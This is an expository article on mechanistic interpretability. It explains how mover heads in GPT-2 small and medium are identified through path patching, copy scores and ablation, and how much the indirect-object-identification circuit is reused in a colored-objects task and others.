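# Reuse of Indirect-Object Mover Heads Across Tasks, Model Sizes and Training

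## Mover heads, the indirect object task and what counts as reuse

Mover heads are components of transformer language models, the family of neural networks that includes GPT-2 and most later text generators. These models take in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and give every token in their vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, for how well it fits as the next one. An attention head is a small unit that carries information from one position in the text to another. A mover head is an attention head that attends from the last position to an earlier token and raises that token's logit, in effect copying it.

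The best-known examples come from GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how this model completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The sensible next word is "Mary", and the model produces it largely through three heads that copy her name to the end of the prompt, which Wang and colleagues called name movers. The task, called indirect object identification (IOI), is to complete the sentence with the name that has appeared once, not the one that has appeared twice. Whether the three heads move only names or whatever word the context calls for is a separate question.

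Whether models reuse heads across tasks matters for mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks. Researchers in the field usually explain a model's behavior on a task by finding a circuit, a small set of components and connections that accounts for most of that behavior. Finding a circuit is laborious, and it explains only one task. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) noted that if a model handles every task differently, a complete collection of circuits would be no easier to understand than the model itself. If the same components recur, what a researcher learns about a head in one task predicts something about its role in the next. But Li and Subramani (2026) point out in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* that a circuit that appears for every task reveals little about how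 the model solves any particular one.

### What a head reads and writes

Most of this work relies on the description of the transformer in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). At each position in the text, the model keeps a vector, or long list of numbers, called the residual stream. It starts as an encoding of the token and its position. Each layer contains several attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a block that processes every position separately. Each head and MLP reads the stream and adds its output back to it, so a late component can read what a much earlier one wrote. After the final layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into logits.

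GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Researchers name a head by its layer and then its number within that layer, both counted from zero, so head 9.6 is in the tenth layer.

A head's weights determine two things. One is where the head attends. The head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at each position up to and including it, and the match between query and key sets how much attention each position receives. The attention weights sum to one. The other is what the head writes: it computes a value vector at each attended position, and an output matrix turns the weighted mix of values into the vector that the head adds to the stream. For position i the result is

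hᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · W · xⱼ

where xⱼ is the residual stream at position j, Aᵢⱼ is the attention from i to j, and W is the product of the output and value matrices. The queries and keys enter only through A. As Elhage and colleagues stress, the choice of source position is therefore separable from what the head does with the information there.

Because of this separation, it is an open question how general name movers are. A head could have a W that copies any token and still attend only to names in the IOI sentences, because its query selects them. With a different query, it might copy something else. An earlier head can influence a later one either through the later head's query or keys, which changes where it attends, or through its values, which changes what it moves.

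### The circuit in GPT-2 small

The standard measure of success on IOI is the logit difference, the score of the right name minus the score of the wrong one. Across 100,000 generated sentences, Wang and colleagues found an average difference of 3.56 for GPT-2 small, and the right name scored higher in 99.3% of them. Logits are on a logarithmic scale, so a difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". The measure compares only the two names, so it leaves out whatever makes the model predict a name in the first place.

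In the running example, duplicate-token heads (0.1 and 3.0) attend from the second "John" to the first "John". Induction heads (5.5 and 6.9) also detect the repetition, by attending to the token after the first "John", which two previous-token heads (2.2 and 4.11) have marked as following that name. At the final word "to", four inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) attend to the second "John" and pass information about the repetition into the queries of the name movers. The name movers (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) attend to names earlier in the sentence. The inhibition signal reduces their attention to "John", so they attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name into the prediction.

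The inhibition signal has two parts, one for which word to avoid and one for which position to avoid. Wang and colleagues separated them by feeding the inhibition heads' outputs from altered sentences into the original run, and found that the logit difference roughly follows

2.31 · P + 0.99 · T

where P is 1 when the position signal is intact and −1 when it is reversed, and T is the same for the token signal, with 0 for a random name. Position counts for more than twice as much. A pointer to a position need not have anything to do with names, which is one early hint that the machinery could serve elsewhere.

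The full circuit has 26 heads. Besides those above, it includes two negative mover heads (10.7 and 11.10), which lower the score of the name they attend to; two weaker induction heads; one weaker duplicate-token head; and eight backup heads, which take over part of the copying when the main name movers are disabled. When every head outside the circuit is replaced by its average output, the circuit keeps 87% of the model's logit difference, which is good but incomplete. Wang and colleagues also searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently. For some sets, the resulting logit differences were 3.09 apart, a gap nearly as large as the original logit difference. The study used 15 sentence templates and did not analyze the MLPs in detail.

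### How patching finds the heads that matter

An attention pattern shows where a head attends, but not whether the model's answer depends on that head. To test this, researchers intervene on the model while it runs. The crudest intervention is ablation, which replaces a component's output with zeros or an average. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results, since later components may rely on the average level of their inputs. They instead used averages over sentences with three unrelated names, which keep the information that a name belongs in a given position but remove which name is repeated.

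Activation patching is more selective. It needs two prompts that differ in one respect, such as the running example and its twin "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the right answer is "John". *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) uses this pair. The researcher runs both prompts, then runs the original again with one head's output taken from the twin. If the logit difference falls, that head was carrying information about who gave the drink. But the result combines the head's direct and indirect effects. Head 7.9 might affect the logits directly, through 8.6, or through the queries of the name movers.

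Path patching separates these routes. To measure how much 7.9 matters through the query of name mover 9.9, it takes four forward passes (a forward pass is one run of the model from input to logits):

1. Run the twin prompt and store the output of every component.
2. Run the original prompt and store the same.
3. Run the original again, with the output of 7.9 taken from the twin. Hold all other attention heads at their stored outputs from the original, but let the MLPs recompute. Record the query that 9.9 would now form.
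4. Run the original once more, insert only that recorded query into 9.9, let everything after it respond as usual, and read off the logit difference.

The fall in logit difference now measures the effect of a single connection, from sender to receiver. If the receiver is the end of the residual stream instead of another head, the method gives the sender's direct effect on the prediction. Wang and colleagues averaged over more than 200 pairs of prompts, where the second prompt in each pair had three random names. They worked backward from the logits. They first looked for heads that act on the logits, then heads that act on those heads' queries, and then heads that act on the values of the inhibition heads.

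Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended path patching from one sender to any set of paths through a model. They noted that the method locates the parts that matter for a behavior but doesn't show what those parts compute, and that a finding on one set of prompts may not hold on another. *The Same But Different* (2024), a comparison of models trained in different languages, calls path patching the most widely accepted technique in the field but notes that on its own it only identifies important heads. Further tests are needed to show that one of these heads is a mover.

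Patching is also slow. A connection from one component's output to another's input counts as an edge, and GPT-2 small has 32,491 of them. Edge attribution patching, which the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda introduced in 2023, estimates the effect of patching every edge from two forward passes and one backward pass. The backward pass yields gradients: how fast the loss L would change if the input to a component shifted slightly. For IOI, L is the logit difference with its sign reversed. The estimate for an edge from component u to component v is

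(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥL

where zᵤ and z′ᵤ are the outputs of u on the original and on the altered prompt, and ∇ᵥL is the gradient at the input to v. This is a straight-line extrapolation from the original prompt, and it goes wrong where the loss is flat at that point but steep a little further off. An edge that matters a great deal can then score near zero.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, dealt with this by borrowing a technique called integrated gradients. Their version, EAP-IG, blends the input encodings of the two prompts in several proportions, computes the gradient at each blend and uses the average in place of the single gradient. Five blends were enough in practice. The speed makes large surveys possible. Tigges and colleagues, for instance, analyzed 154 saved versions of each model, then used path patching to check which types of head the circuits contained.

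The scores only estimate the effects of real patching. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports a weak relation between the plain version's scores and those effects (R² = 0.27, a correlation of about 0.5). For EAP-IG, Hanna and colleagues found correlations above 0.8 on all six of their tasks. They also measured faithfulness, the share of the model's performance that survives when everything outside the circuit receives activations from the altered prompt. Both gradient methods did poorly on IOI by this measure. With logit difference as the metric, their circuits leveled off near 0.6, while circuits from real patching scores quickly passed 0.8.

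The choice of method can also change which components appear in a circuit. Li and Subramani ran EAP-IG and a related technique, relevance patching, on the same tasks and models. The two circuits for a given task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, meaning that 23% of the components found by either method were found by both. If one study uses EAP-IG and another uses path patching, differences between their lists of heads may come from the methods rather than the models. Comparisons are more reliable when the same method produced both circuits.

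### Same head, same role, same algorithm

"Reuse" can mean that the same head is used again, that a different head performs the same function, or that the same sequence of steps recurs. These claims differ in strength and need different evidence.

The strictest kind of reuse is reuse of the same head. It would hold if, say, head 9.9 of GPT-2 small copied names in one task and some other kind of word in another. It makes sense only within one model, because a head's number only labels its position. The outputs of the heads in a layer are summed, so shuffling the heads within the layer, along with their weights, would not change what the model does. Two models also don't share a coordinate system. Elhage and colleagues observe that rotating the whole residual stream, together with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. So head 9.9 in GPT-2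 small and head 9.9 in GPT-2 medium, which trained separately, share only a label.

Checkpoints, which are copies of one model saved at intervals during training, are the exception. Each training step alters the weights a little, so head 9.9 at one checkpoint is a modified version of head 9.9 at the previous one. A researcher can follow the head through training and see whether it keeps its function.

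Two heads play the same role if both pass the tests for it, even if their layer and index differ. A mover head must attend from the last position to a candidate word, raise that word's score, and measurably affect the answer. These tests can be applied to any transformer, which allows comparison between models of different sizes and families. The strength of any claim of reuse depends on how strict the tests are, because with a lenient threshold, mover heads will turn up almost anywhere.

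The claim that two models use the same algorithm is a claim about how the roles of their heads connect. To show that a second model solves IOI as GPT-2 small does, one needs evidence that its inhibition heads act on the queries of its mover heads, and that heads which detect repetition act on the values of its inhibition heads. Path patching between groups of heads can provide this evidence for any model. Tigges and colleagues made this distinction between heads and algorithm when they reported that individual heads changed during training while the steps the heads carried out stayed the same. Whether two algorithms count as the same also depends on how finely one describes the steps. "Find the relevant word and copy it" fits nearly every task whose answer is in the prompt, so finding it again is weaker evidence of reuse than finding "detect the repeated word, suppress it, copy the other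 one", which fits far fewer tasks.

Evidence for one kind of reuse isn't necessarily evidence for another. A head can be reused in a different role, as the induction heads in the IOI circuit are. Researchers knew that such heads continue repeated sequences, for example by completing a later "N" with "athan" after "Nathan" has appeared once. Wang and colleagues found that in the IOI circuit, the output of these heads mainly gives the inhibition heads the position of the first "John". Mover heads can also keep their role in a different algorithm. In a task about the colors of objects, Merullo and colleagues found movers whose queries depended mainly on a signal for which word to copy, whereas IOI relies on a signal for which word to avoid.

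## How a head is shown to be a name mover

A head is a name mover if it attends from the last position to the right name and copies whatever name it attends to. Wang and colleagues found evidence of both behaviors in heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 with four tests, and later studies have used several of these tests on other tasks and models. None of the tests is enough alone, and their limitations affect any claim that a head is reused in a second task.

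### Direct effect and attention

Wang and colleagues started at the output, using path patching to measure each head's direct effect on the logits. Only a few heads in the final layers had a large effect. Replacing the output of head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 sharply lowered the logit difference, while replacing the output of the negative movers, 10.7 and 11.10, raised it.

A large direct effect doesn't show how a head contributes. A head can increase the logit difference by raising the score of "Mary" or by lowering the score of "John". It can also raise the score of "Mary" without attending to the name, if an earlier head has already brought the name to the last position.

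From the last position, the three heads gave the right name an average attention weight of 0.59. This is consistent with copying, but heads with other functions also attend to names. The inhibition heads give the second "John" an average weight of 0.51, and the negative movers attend to names too. The vector at the position of "Mary" also holds more than the name by layer 9, since every earlier layer has added to it, so a head that reads from that position may be using other information.

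### Attention against output

To connect the two observations, Wang and colleagues compared how much attention a head gives a name with how strongly it promotes that name. The unembedding matrix, which converts the model's final vector into logits, contains one vector for each token. If h is a head's output at the last position and u is the unembedding vector for a name, the dot product

h · u

is roughly what the head adds to that name's logit. Wang and colleagues computed it for both names on 500 samples and plotted it against attention, adding together the attention on the two occurrences of "John". The correlation was above 0.81. The more a head attended to a name, the more it raised that name's score.

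An example with made-up numbers shows how this produces the right answer. Suppose a head adds 5 logits to a name for each unit of attention, and puts 0.6 of its attention on "Mary" and 0.1 on "John". It adds 5 × 0.6 = 3.0 to the logit of "Mary" and 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 to that of "John", so it adds 2.5 to the logit difference. If it put 0.35 on each name instead, it would add 1.75 to both and nothing to the difference, even though it would copy just as well. Copying helps on IOI only when the head attends to one name more than the other.

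The dot products are approximate because GPT-2 rescales the final vector with a layer norm before the unembedding. Wang and colleagues tried to correct for this and got similar correlations. More seriously, a correlation doesn't establish that the name's own token supplies what the head writes. Earlier components could have already computed "Mary" as the answer, and both directed the head's attention to her name and supplied the information it writes. All the samples also come from the IOI templates, where the candidate answers are always names.

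### The copy score

The copy score avoids the first of these problems by leaving attention out altogether. It tests only the head's output-value matrix W. The calculation has four steps:

1. Run a sentence through the model's first layer, including that layer's MLP, and take the residual stream x at the position of a name.
2. Multiply x by W. The result is what the head would write if it gave that position all its attention.
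3. Apply the final layer norm and then the unembedding matrix, which gives a score for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary.
4. Check whether the original name is among the five tokens with the highest scores.

The copy score is the share of samples that pass this test. Over 1,000 samples, Wang and colleagues found that heads 9.9, 10.0 and 9.6 all scored above 95%, though they don't give a separate figure for each. The average head scored below 20%. For the negative movers, they reversed the sign of W, so that a head passes when it pushes the name down. These heads scored 98% on the reversed test, against 12% for an average head.

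The calculation starts after the first MLP rather than from the raw token encoding, because that MLP seems to build much of the model's representation of a token. When Wang and colleagues knocked it out, the logit difference changed sign, whereas knocking out any single later MLP did little harm. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) treats the first MLP's output as the model's "effective embedding", the first representation of a word that later heads receive.

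A score above 95% is far beyond chance, since a random ranking would put the name in the top five about once in 10,000 tries. Compared with that rate, the averages for ordinary heads are also surprisingly high. If a typical head passes even 10% of the time, some tendency to copy names is common in GPT-2 small, and a moderate copy score isn't enough to identify a name mover. Researchers choose the cutoff for the label. Tigges and colleagues set it at 10% for another family of models, but also required the head to affect the answer.

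The copy score also doesn't measure when a head attends to a name. In the experiment that separated the position and token signals, Wang and colleagues reversed both, and the logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16 because the name movers attended to the first "John" and copied that name. The heads' weights, and so their copy scores, had not changed. A high score therefore can't show that a head helps with a task.

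The calculation itself has two further limitations. The layer norm rescales the head's output, so a head with a weak output can score as high as one with a strong output. The test also gives the head a vector from the start of the model, while a head in layer 9 or 10 normally receives one that many other components have changed.

### Do these heads copy only names?

Wang and colleagues scored the heads on names alone. A head could score above 95% whether it copies any word in the vocabulary, only capitalized words, or only names. Only tests on other kinds of words can distinguish these possibilities.

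In one such test, from the original study, Wang and colleagues generated sequences of 100 random tokens, repeated each sequence once, and measured how much each head's output promoted the next token in the repeat. Most of the mover heads, including the backups, wrote in that token's direction, and the negative movers wrote against it. Random tokens are rarely names, so at least some of these heads respond to more than names. But this result describes most of the group and doesn't include a copy score for any one head on words in general.

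McDougall and colleagues tested the output-value weights of the negative mover 10.7 on the whole vocabulary. For 84.7% of tokens, the token itself was among the ten that the head would suppress most if it attended to that token. They then tested the head's query and key weights, which determine where it attends. For 95.7% of tokens, a query built from the prediction of a token matched that token's own key better than any other. They caution that such idealized inputs don't fully represent what the head receives in practice. Still, the two tests cover both what the head does to a word and when it attends to one, while the copy score covers only the former.

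Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, extended the weights test from copying to 20 relations between words, such as a country and its capital or a verb and its past tense. Their method multiplies the token encodings by a head's output-value matrix and then by the unembedding, which gives a score for every pair of input and output tokens. They then measure the share of a relation's word pairs in which the second word ranks near the top when the head receives the first, and count the head as implementing the relation if that share is at least 15%. For copying in GPT-2 and several other models, the word must rank first, a stricter rule than Wang and colleagues' top five.

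In the six models they surveyed, from GPT-2 xl to Llama-3.1 70B, heads often implement several relations, and single heads tend to implement more of them in the smaller models. The 15% threshold is low, so some of these extra abilities may never matter in use. Still, a high score for copying names is no evidence that a head does nothing else. The label "name mover" describes what the three heads did in the sentences where Wang and colleagues found them, not everything their weights can do.

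Weight-based scores predict behavior reasonably well, at least for name copying. In Llama-3.1 8B, a much larger model that Meta released in 2024, Elhelo and Geva found a correlation of 0.95 between a head's name-copying score and how often the head promoted the name in prompts. In one set of ablations, removing the heads with the highest name-copying scores cut accuracy on name-copying prompts from 1.00 to 0.24, while removing random heads had no effect. The correlation was weaker for some other relations. For mapping a word to its last letter, it was 0.67 without context and 0.36 with it, which suggests that some heads behave differently depending on the surrounding text.

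Researchers can also run an output-value test on material from a different task. *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* (2024) reports a version that uses capital letters instead of names. The heads it tests include 8.11, which isn't part of the IOI circuit. Merullo and colleagues concluded that part of the IOI circuit is a general routine for copying from a list of options.

### Backup heads and the trouble with ablation

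Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5%, even though those heads seem to do most of the copying. When they repeated the path patching with the name movers disabled, they found that other heads had taken over. They labeled eight of these heads backup name movers because each belonged to no other group in the circuit and had a direct effect above 2%, a cutoff they call arbitrary.

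Four of the eight backup heads (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) resemble the name movers even when no heads have been removed. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to "Mary" and the first "John" and copy both. Head 11.2 attends more to the first "John", and head 9.7 attends to the second.

Removing heads one after another can be just as misleading. When Wang and colleagues removed 9.9 from the circuit, the logit difference fell by 0.36, and removing 10.0 as well lowered it by another 0.35. Path patching shows that 9.6 directly supports the right name, but removing it after the other two raised the logit difference by 0.20, as if the head harmed the answer. Both results can be true because path patching to the logits holds every other head at its original output, while an ablation lets later heads respond to the removal.

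McDougall and colleagues worked out part of how the later heads respond. The weights of the backup heads make them attend less to a name that the name movers are already copying. Without the name movers, the backups attend to the name more and copy it themselves. The negative movers, in contrast, have a weaker effect without the name movers. One of them, head 10.7, is a copy suppression head, which lowers the score of an earlier token that the model is already about to predict. When the name movers stop promoting "Mary", head 10.7 lowers that name's score by less.

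McDougall and colleagues measured how much each kind of response matters by comparing every later head's contribution to the logit difference before and after they removed the name movers. The two negative movers accounted for 39% of the total compensation. The backups are harder to explain. Removing the direction that encodes the right name from the name movers' output had little effect on most backups, so they must respond to some other part of that output.

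Researchers also haven't settled why a model would have backups at all. Wang and colleagues suspected dropout, a training technique that encourages redundancy by randomly disabling parts of a network. But McDougall and colleagues found a weaker form of copy suppression in Pythia, a family of open models trained without dropout, so at least that part of the compensation doesn't depend on dropout.

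*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) disputes the idea that the model repairs itself in these experiments. It argues that the heads that oppose the name movers already do so in the intact model. Its test on GPT-2 small swaps the outputs of heads 9.6 and 9.9 between paired prompts, at strengths from a quarter of a full swap to four times a full swap. It then compares ten circuit heads in layers 10 and 11, which the swap can affect, with ten in layer 8 or earlier, which it can't. This explanation fits the negative movers well, since they lower the right name's score in normal runs too. It is harder to apply to a head that does little until the name movers are removed.

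Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, looked for heads of that kind. In their experiments, removing the three name movers cost 0.28 of a logit difference of 2.57, or about 11%. Removing them together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects. Their method scores every other head u by how much its importance grows:

growth(u) = effect of removing u without the name movers − effect of removing u with them present

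A head scores zero if its effect is the same in both conditions, including when it has no effect in either. A dormant backup head scores high because its effect appears only after the removal.

Gong and colleagues then tested how well this ranking separates the eight known backups from the other heads. They report the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup, where 0.5 is guessing. Their method scored 0.941. Ranking heads by ordinary ablation, which measures the effect of removing each one from the intact model, scored 0.603, only slightly better than guessing.

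Some of that success is circular, because Wang and colleagues had also identified the backups by their behavior after the name movers were removed. Two further checks are more independent. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads, matched to the name movers for depth and damage, the ranking fell to 0.40, so the backups respond specifically to the loss of the name movers. When they removed the name movers but fixed the outputs of the heads their method had selected at their normal values, the logit difference dropped sharply, so those heads do compensate for the loss.

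The problem also occurs outside IOI. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured individual heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of the model's training text. If nothing compensated, removing a head should lower a token's logit by about the head's direct effect. For many heads in later layers, the logit fell by less than this because the model partly compensated. A second task may therefore rely on a mover head even if the model still answers correctly without it. A head that starts copying only after the removal may contribute little in the intact model.

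## Comparing the heads used for names and for colored objects

To test whether name movers also copy other kinds of words, Merullo and colleagues traced two circuits in the same model, one for IOI and one for a task whose answer is a color. They used path patching for both, so differences between the two lists of heads should come from the tasks and not the method. About 78% of the heads were the same, including the most important movers. The importance of that figure depends on how they counted and how much overlap any two tasks would show.

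### From GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium

GPT-2 small does poorly on the color task, so Merullo and colleagues moved to GPT-2 medium, which has 384 heads (24 layers of 16). Head numbers from GPT-2 small do not correspond to those in a separately trained model, so the researchers had to find the IOI circuit again.

It wasn't certain that GPT-2 medium would handle the names task the way the smaller model does. Wang and colleagues looked briefly at GPT-2 medium in 2022 and found that, as in the smaller model, only a few heads act directly on the logits. But not all of those heads attend to the two names, which suggested that the larger model does something more complicated.

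Merullo and colleagues used 1,000 IOI sentences, such as one in which Matthew and Robert have fun at school and Robert then gives someone a ring. GPT-2 medium scored the right name above the repeated one in every sentence. Using path patching, they found all the types of head known from GPT-2 small, connected in the same way. The inhibition heads are 12.3, 13.4 and a third that the paper gives as 13.13 in some places and 13.14 in others. The mover heads include 14.14, 15.14, 16.15, 17.4, 18.5 and 19.15. The algorithm therefore recurs in a second model, though one from the same family.

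GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium differ mainly in their negative mover heads. In GPT-2 small, heads 10.7 and 11.10 lower the score of the right name. Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads hedge the prediction, which would limit the loss when the model is wrong. GPT-2 medium has one active negative mover, 19.1, which attends to the second mention of the repeated name instead. It lowers that name's score, which increases the logit difference between the two names, and it contributes more to that difference than any other head.

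The two kinds of negative mover do the same thing to a word they attend to, but they differ in which word that is. Merullo and colleagues traced the query of head 19.1 mainly to heads 16.0, 18.2 and 18.9, which are mostly different from the heads that guide the ordinary movers. They speculate that GPT-2 medium uses separate signals for what to copy and what to demote, and that this may come with scale. Copy suppression, McDougall and colleagues' account of head 10.7, doesn't obviously fit 19.1, because 19.1 attends to a name that the model is not about to predict.

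### The Colored Objects task

The color task is a simplified version of one from BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tests for language models. Each prompt starts with a worked example, made up of a list of three objects on a table (such as an orange textbook, a red puzzle and a purple cup), a question about the color of one of them, and the answer. A new list follows, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, with a question about the color of the pencil. The prompt ends with a colon, after which the answer should appear.

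Each prompt lists three colored objects, drawn from 17 kinds of household object and eight colors, and no list repeats an object or color. Merullo and colleagues generated 1,000 prompts and paired each with one that differs only in which object the question asks about. Since the colors in the two prompts are the same, patching from one to the other changes only the information about which object matters. The method can therefore find heads that help choose among the three colors, but not heads that make the model answer with a color in the first place.

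GPT-2 medium always answered with one of the three colors in the new list, but it chose the right one only 49.6% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. The circuit for this task therefore explains a fairly weak preference for the right color, whereas the IOI circuit explains a choice the model gets right every time.

Both tasks contain a repeated word and require the model to copy one item from a short list, though they otherwise appear to have little in common. In IOI, the repeated word is the wrong answer, so the model has to avoid copying it. In the color task, the repeated word is "pencil", and the right answer comes just before its first mention, so the model can use the repetition to locate the answer.

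### The color circuit, traced backward

#### Movers

Path patching to the logits identified a large group of movers in the last third of the model that account for almost all of the logit difference. Head 15.14 contributes 28% and 16.15 contributes 13%, and 17.4, 18.5 and 19.15 also have sizable effects. All five are also movers in the IOI circuit, but 18.5 matters much more for names than for colors, where 15.14 contributes the most.

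To check that these heads copy colors, Merullo and colleagues repeated the comparison of attention and output that Wang and colleagues had used for names. The heads attend to the three colors in the new list, and the more attention a head gives a color, the more strongly it writes in the direction of that color's token. So "name mover" is too narrow a label, at least in GPT-2 medium, because the same heads copy either names or colors, depending on which the sentence calls for.

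However, they don't copy all colors equally well. Head 19.15 is oversensitive to "brown" and, to a lesser extent, "orange". It promotes "brown" whenever the word appears in the new list, or even only in the worked example, and this causes a large share of the model's errors. The model is also sensitive to the order of the objects.

#### Content gatherers

Path patching to the movers' queries identifies the heads that influence what the movers attend to. On IOI, these are the inhibition heads. On the color task, they are 11.6, 11.7 and 12.15, with a smaller contribution from 13.3. From the last position, these heads attend mostly to the object in the question and to the word "color", and they bring information about the question to that position, where the movers form their queries. Merullo and colleagues called them content gatherer heads, a term from Lieberum and colleagues' study of how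 Chinchilla, a much larger DeepMind model, answers multiple-choice questions.

If the gatherers supply all the information about which object the question concerns, blocking them should leave the movers choosing among the three colors at random. Merullo and colleagues tested this by blocking the gatherers' attention from the last position to the words of the question. Accuracy fell to 35%, close to the 33% expected from guessing. As a control, they blocked three randomly chosen heads from the same layers that seemed to play no part in gathering, and repeated this with three random seeds. Accuracy stayed at 49.9%, plus or minus one point.

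This is good evidence that the gatherers matter, and the control rules out the possibility that blocking any three heads at that depth would do the same damage. But the intact model scores only about 16 percentage points above chance, so the test shows that these heads account for nearly all of a small advantage.

In further experiments, blocking attention to just the object in the question reduced accuracy to about chance, and setting the heads' output to zero had a similar effect. Blocking attention to "color" didn't reduce accuracy, perhaps because the worked example also shows that the answer should be a color. Merullo and colleagues also found that when the right color was first or third in the list, blocking attention to the object made the five main movers attend less to the right color and more to the wrong ones, as one would expect if the gatherers act through the movers' queries.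 This didn't happen when the right color was in the middle, possibly because the model is sensitive to order.

#### Duplicate-token and induction heads

The gatherers read most of their information at the second mention of "pencil". Path patching to their values at that position identifies induction heads such as 9.3 and duplicate-token heads such as 6.4, which attend from the second "pencil" to the first one or to the token after it. Many of the same heads detect the repeated name in IOI. Merullo and colleagues checked these roles outside both tasks by running the model on repeated sequences of random tokens. The important heads at this stage again scored strongly as duplicate-token or induction heads.

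Since "blue" comes before "pencil", an induction head that attends to the token after "pencil" can't be copying the color. It more likely contributes information about where the first "pencil" is, as the induction heads do for the repeated name in IOI. These experiments don't explain how the movers get from that position to the color one token earlier.

#### The heads that drop out

The three inhibition heads and the negative mover from the IOI circuit are absent from the color circuit. The inhibition heads still attend to the three colors in the new list and to the answer in the worked example, where wrong answers could plausibly be found, but they show no preference for the wrong colors over the right one. Replacing their output with activations from the twin prompt raises the logit difference by 1–3%, so they slightly hurt performance.

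Head 19.1, the most important head on IOI, contributes only about 1% of the logit difference on the color task. It puts most of its attention on the first token of the prompt, which researchers often take as a sign that a head is inactive, and typically gives the relevant colors less than 5%. It still lowers the score of the words it attends to, as it does on IOI.

### What the 78% counts

To compare the circuits, Merullo and colleagues took the top 2% of heads at each stage of path patching for each task. They found 32 heads in at least one of the two circuits and 25 in both. Four heads appear only in the IOI circuit (the three inhibition heads and 19.1) and three only in the color circuit (the content gatherers), so the IOI circuit has 29 heads and the color circuit has 28.

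The 78% is a Jaccard index, which divides the number of components that two sets A and B share by the number that occur in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B| = 25 / (29 + 28 − 25) = 25/32 ≈ 0.78

The Jaccard index is 1 when the sets are identical and 0 when they have nothing in common. A small circuit that lies wholly inside a large one still gets a low score, so some researchers also divide the overlap by the size of the smaller circuit. *Circuit Compositions* (2024) gives both figures for circuits that reverse, swap or shift the parts of a sequence. Their Jaccard indices are between 0.36 and 0.42, but about 60% of the smaller circuit lies inside the larger one. The choice of measure matters less for names and colors, since those circuits are almost the same size. Dividing by the smaller one gives 25/28, or 89%.

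The 2% cutoff affects the result more. Merullo and colleagues chose it as the smallest threshold that included the heads they had already identified as part of the two circuits. Because it selects by rank, it admits the same number of heads at each stage, whether or not they all have a large effect. A stricter or looser cutoff could change both the number of shared heads and the total. The researchers acknowledge that no settled rule determines when a component belongs to a circuit, and they describe their figure as a best attempt.

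The index also gives every head equal weight. The seven heads that the circuits don't share include the most important head for IOI and, for both tasks, the heads that determine where the movers attend. The model can therefore choose its answer in substantially different ways in the two tasks, even with an overlap of 78%. The tasks mostly share the beginning of the process, where the model detects a repetition, and the end, where it copies a word.

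Counting shared heads also doesn't measure how many connections the circuits share. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) compares two circuits for the same task, IOI, and finds a Jaccard index of 64.2% for components but only 4.1% for connections. Much of the overlap in components could come from the circuits' size, since they contain 67.7% and 73.0% of all components, and two random sets that large would have an index of about 54%. The circuits for names and colors are far smaller, so size alone can't explain their overlap. No comparable figure exists for their connections, but it would probably be lower than the 78% overlap in heads, because different heads feed the movers' queries in the two tasks.

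### How much overlap would chance produce?

Suppose someone picked 29 of the model's 384 heads at random for one task and 28 for the other. Each of the 28 would have a 29 in 384 chance of being in the first set, so the expected number of shared heads is

29 × 28 / 384 ≈ 2.1

The corresponding Jaccard index is about 4%. An overlap of 25 heads is far larger, and the probability of getting 25 or more by chance is roughly one in 10³¹.

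That number only rules out overlap by chance, which was already implausible because important heads are not scattered evenly through a trained model. Movers tend to be in the later layers because they act on the prediction, while heads that detect repetition come earlier. A fairer baseline would take this into account. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), a study of heads involved in both flattery and lying, uses the same chance calculation but adds a second test that preserves how the heads are distributed across layers.

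Depth alone wouldn't explain the result. Even if both circuits could draw on only half of the model's heads, the expected overlap would rise from two heads to about four. A more serious possibility is that some heads matter for nearly everything the model does. For example, induction heads respond to any repeated sequence, and a head with a large output can affect many predictions. Two tasks could share such heads without having anything else in common. Li and Subramani object that the study doesn't separate a shared algorithm from components that every task needs. Separating them requires knowing how much the circuits overlap with those for tasks that look different.

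### Greater-than and world capitals

Merullo and colleagues traced two more circuits in GPT-2 medium for this purpose, using 200 examples for each. In the greater-than task, which Hanna, Liu and Variengien introduced in 2023, the model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. In the world-capitals task, it completes sentences such as "The capital of France is". The model can't solve either task by copying a word from the prompt, because the answer doesn't appear there.

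The greater-than circuit has 18 components (nine heads and nine MLPs). The heads bring the digits of the first year to the end of the prompt, and the MLPs do most of the comparison. Three of the components, induction heads 6.15, 7.2 and 9.9, are also in the IOI circuit (3/18, or 17%). The color circuit shares the same three plus 14.14 (4/18, or 22%). The lower figure for IOI is doubtful because elsewhere in the paper 14.14 is one of the main IOI movers. If 14.14 is counted in the IOI circuit, both overlaps are 4/18.

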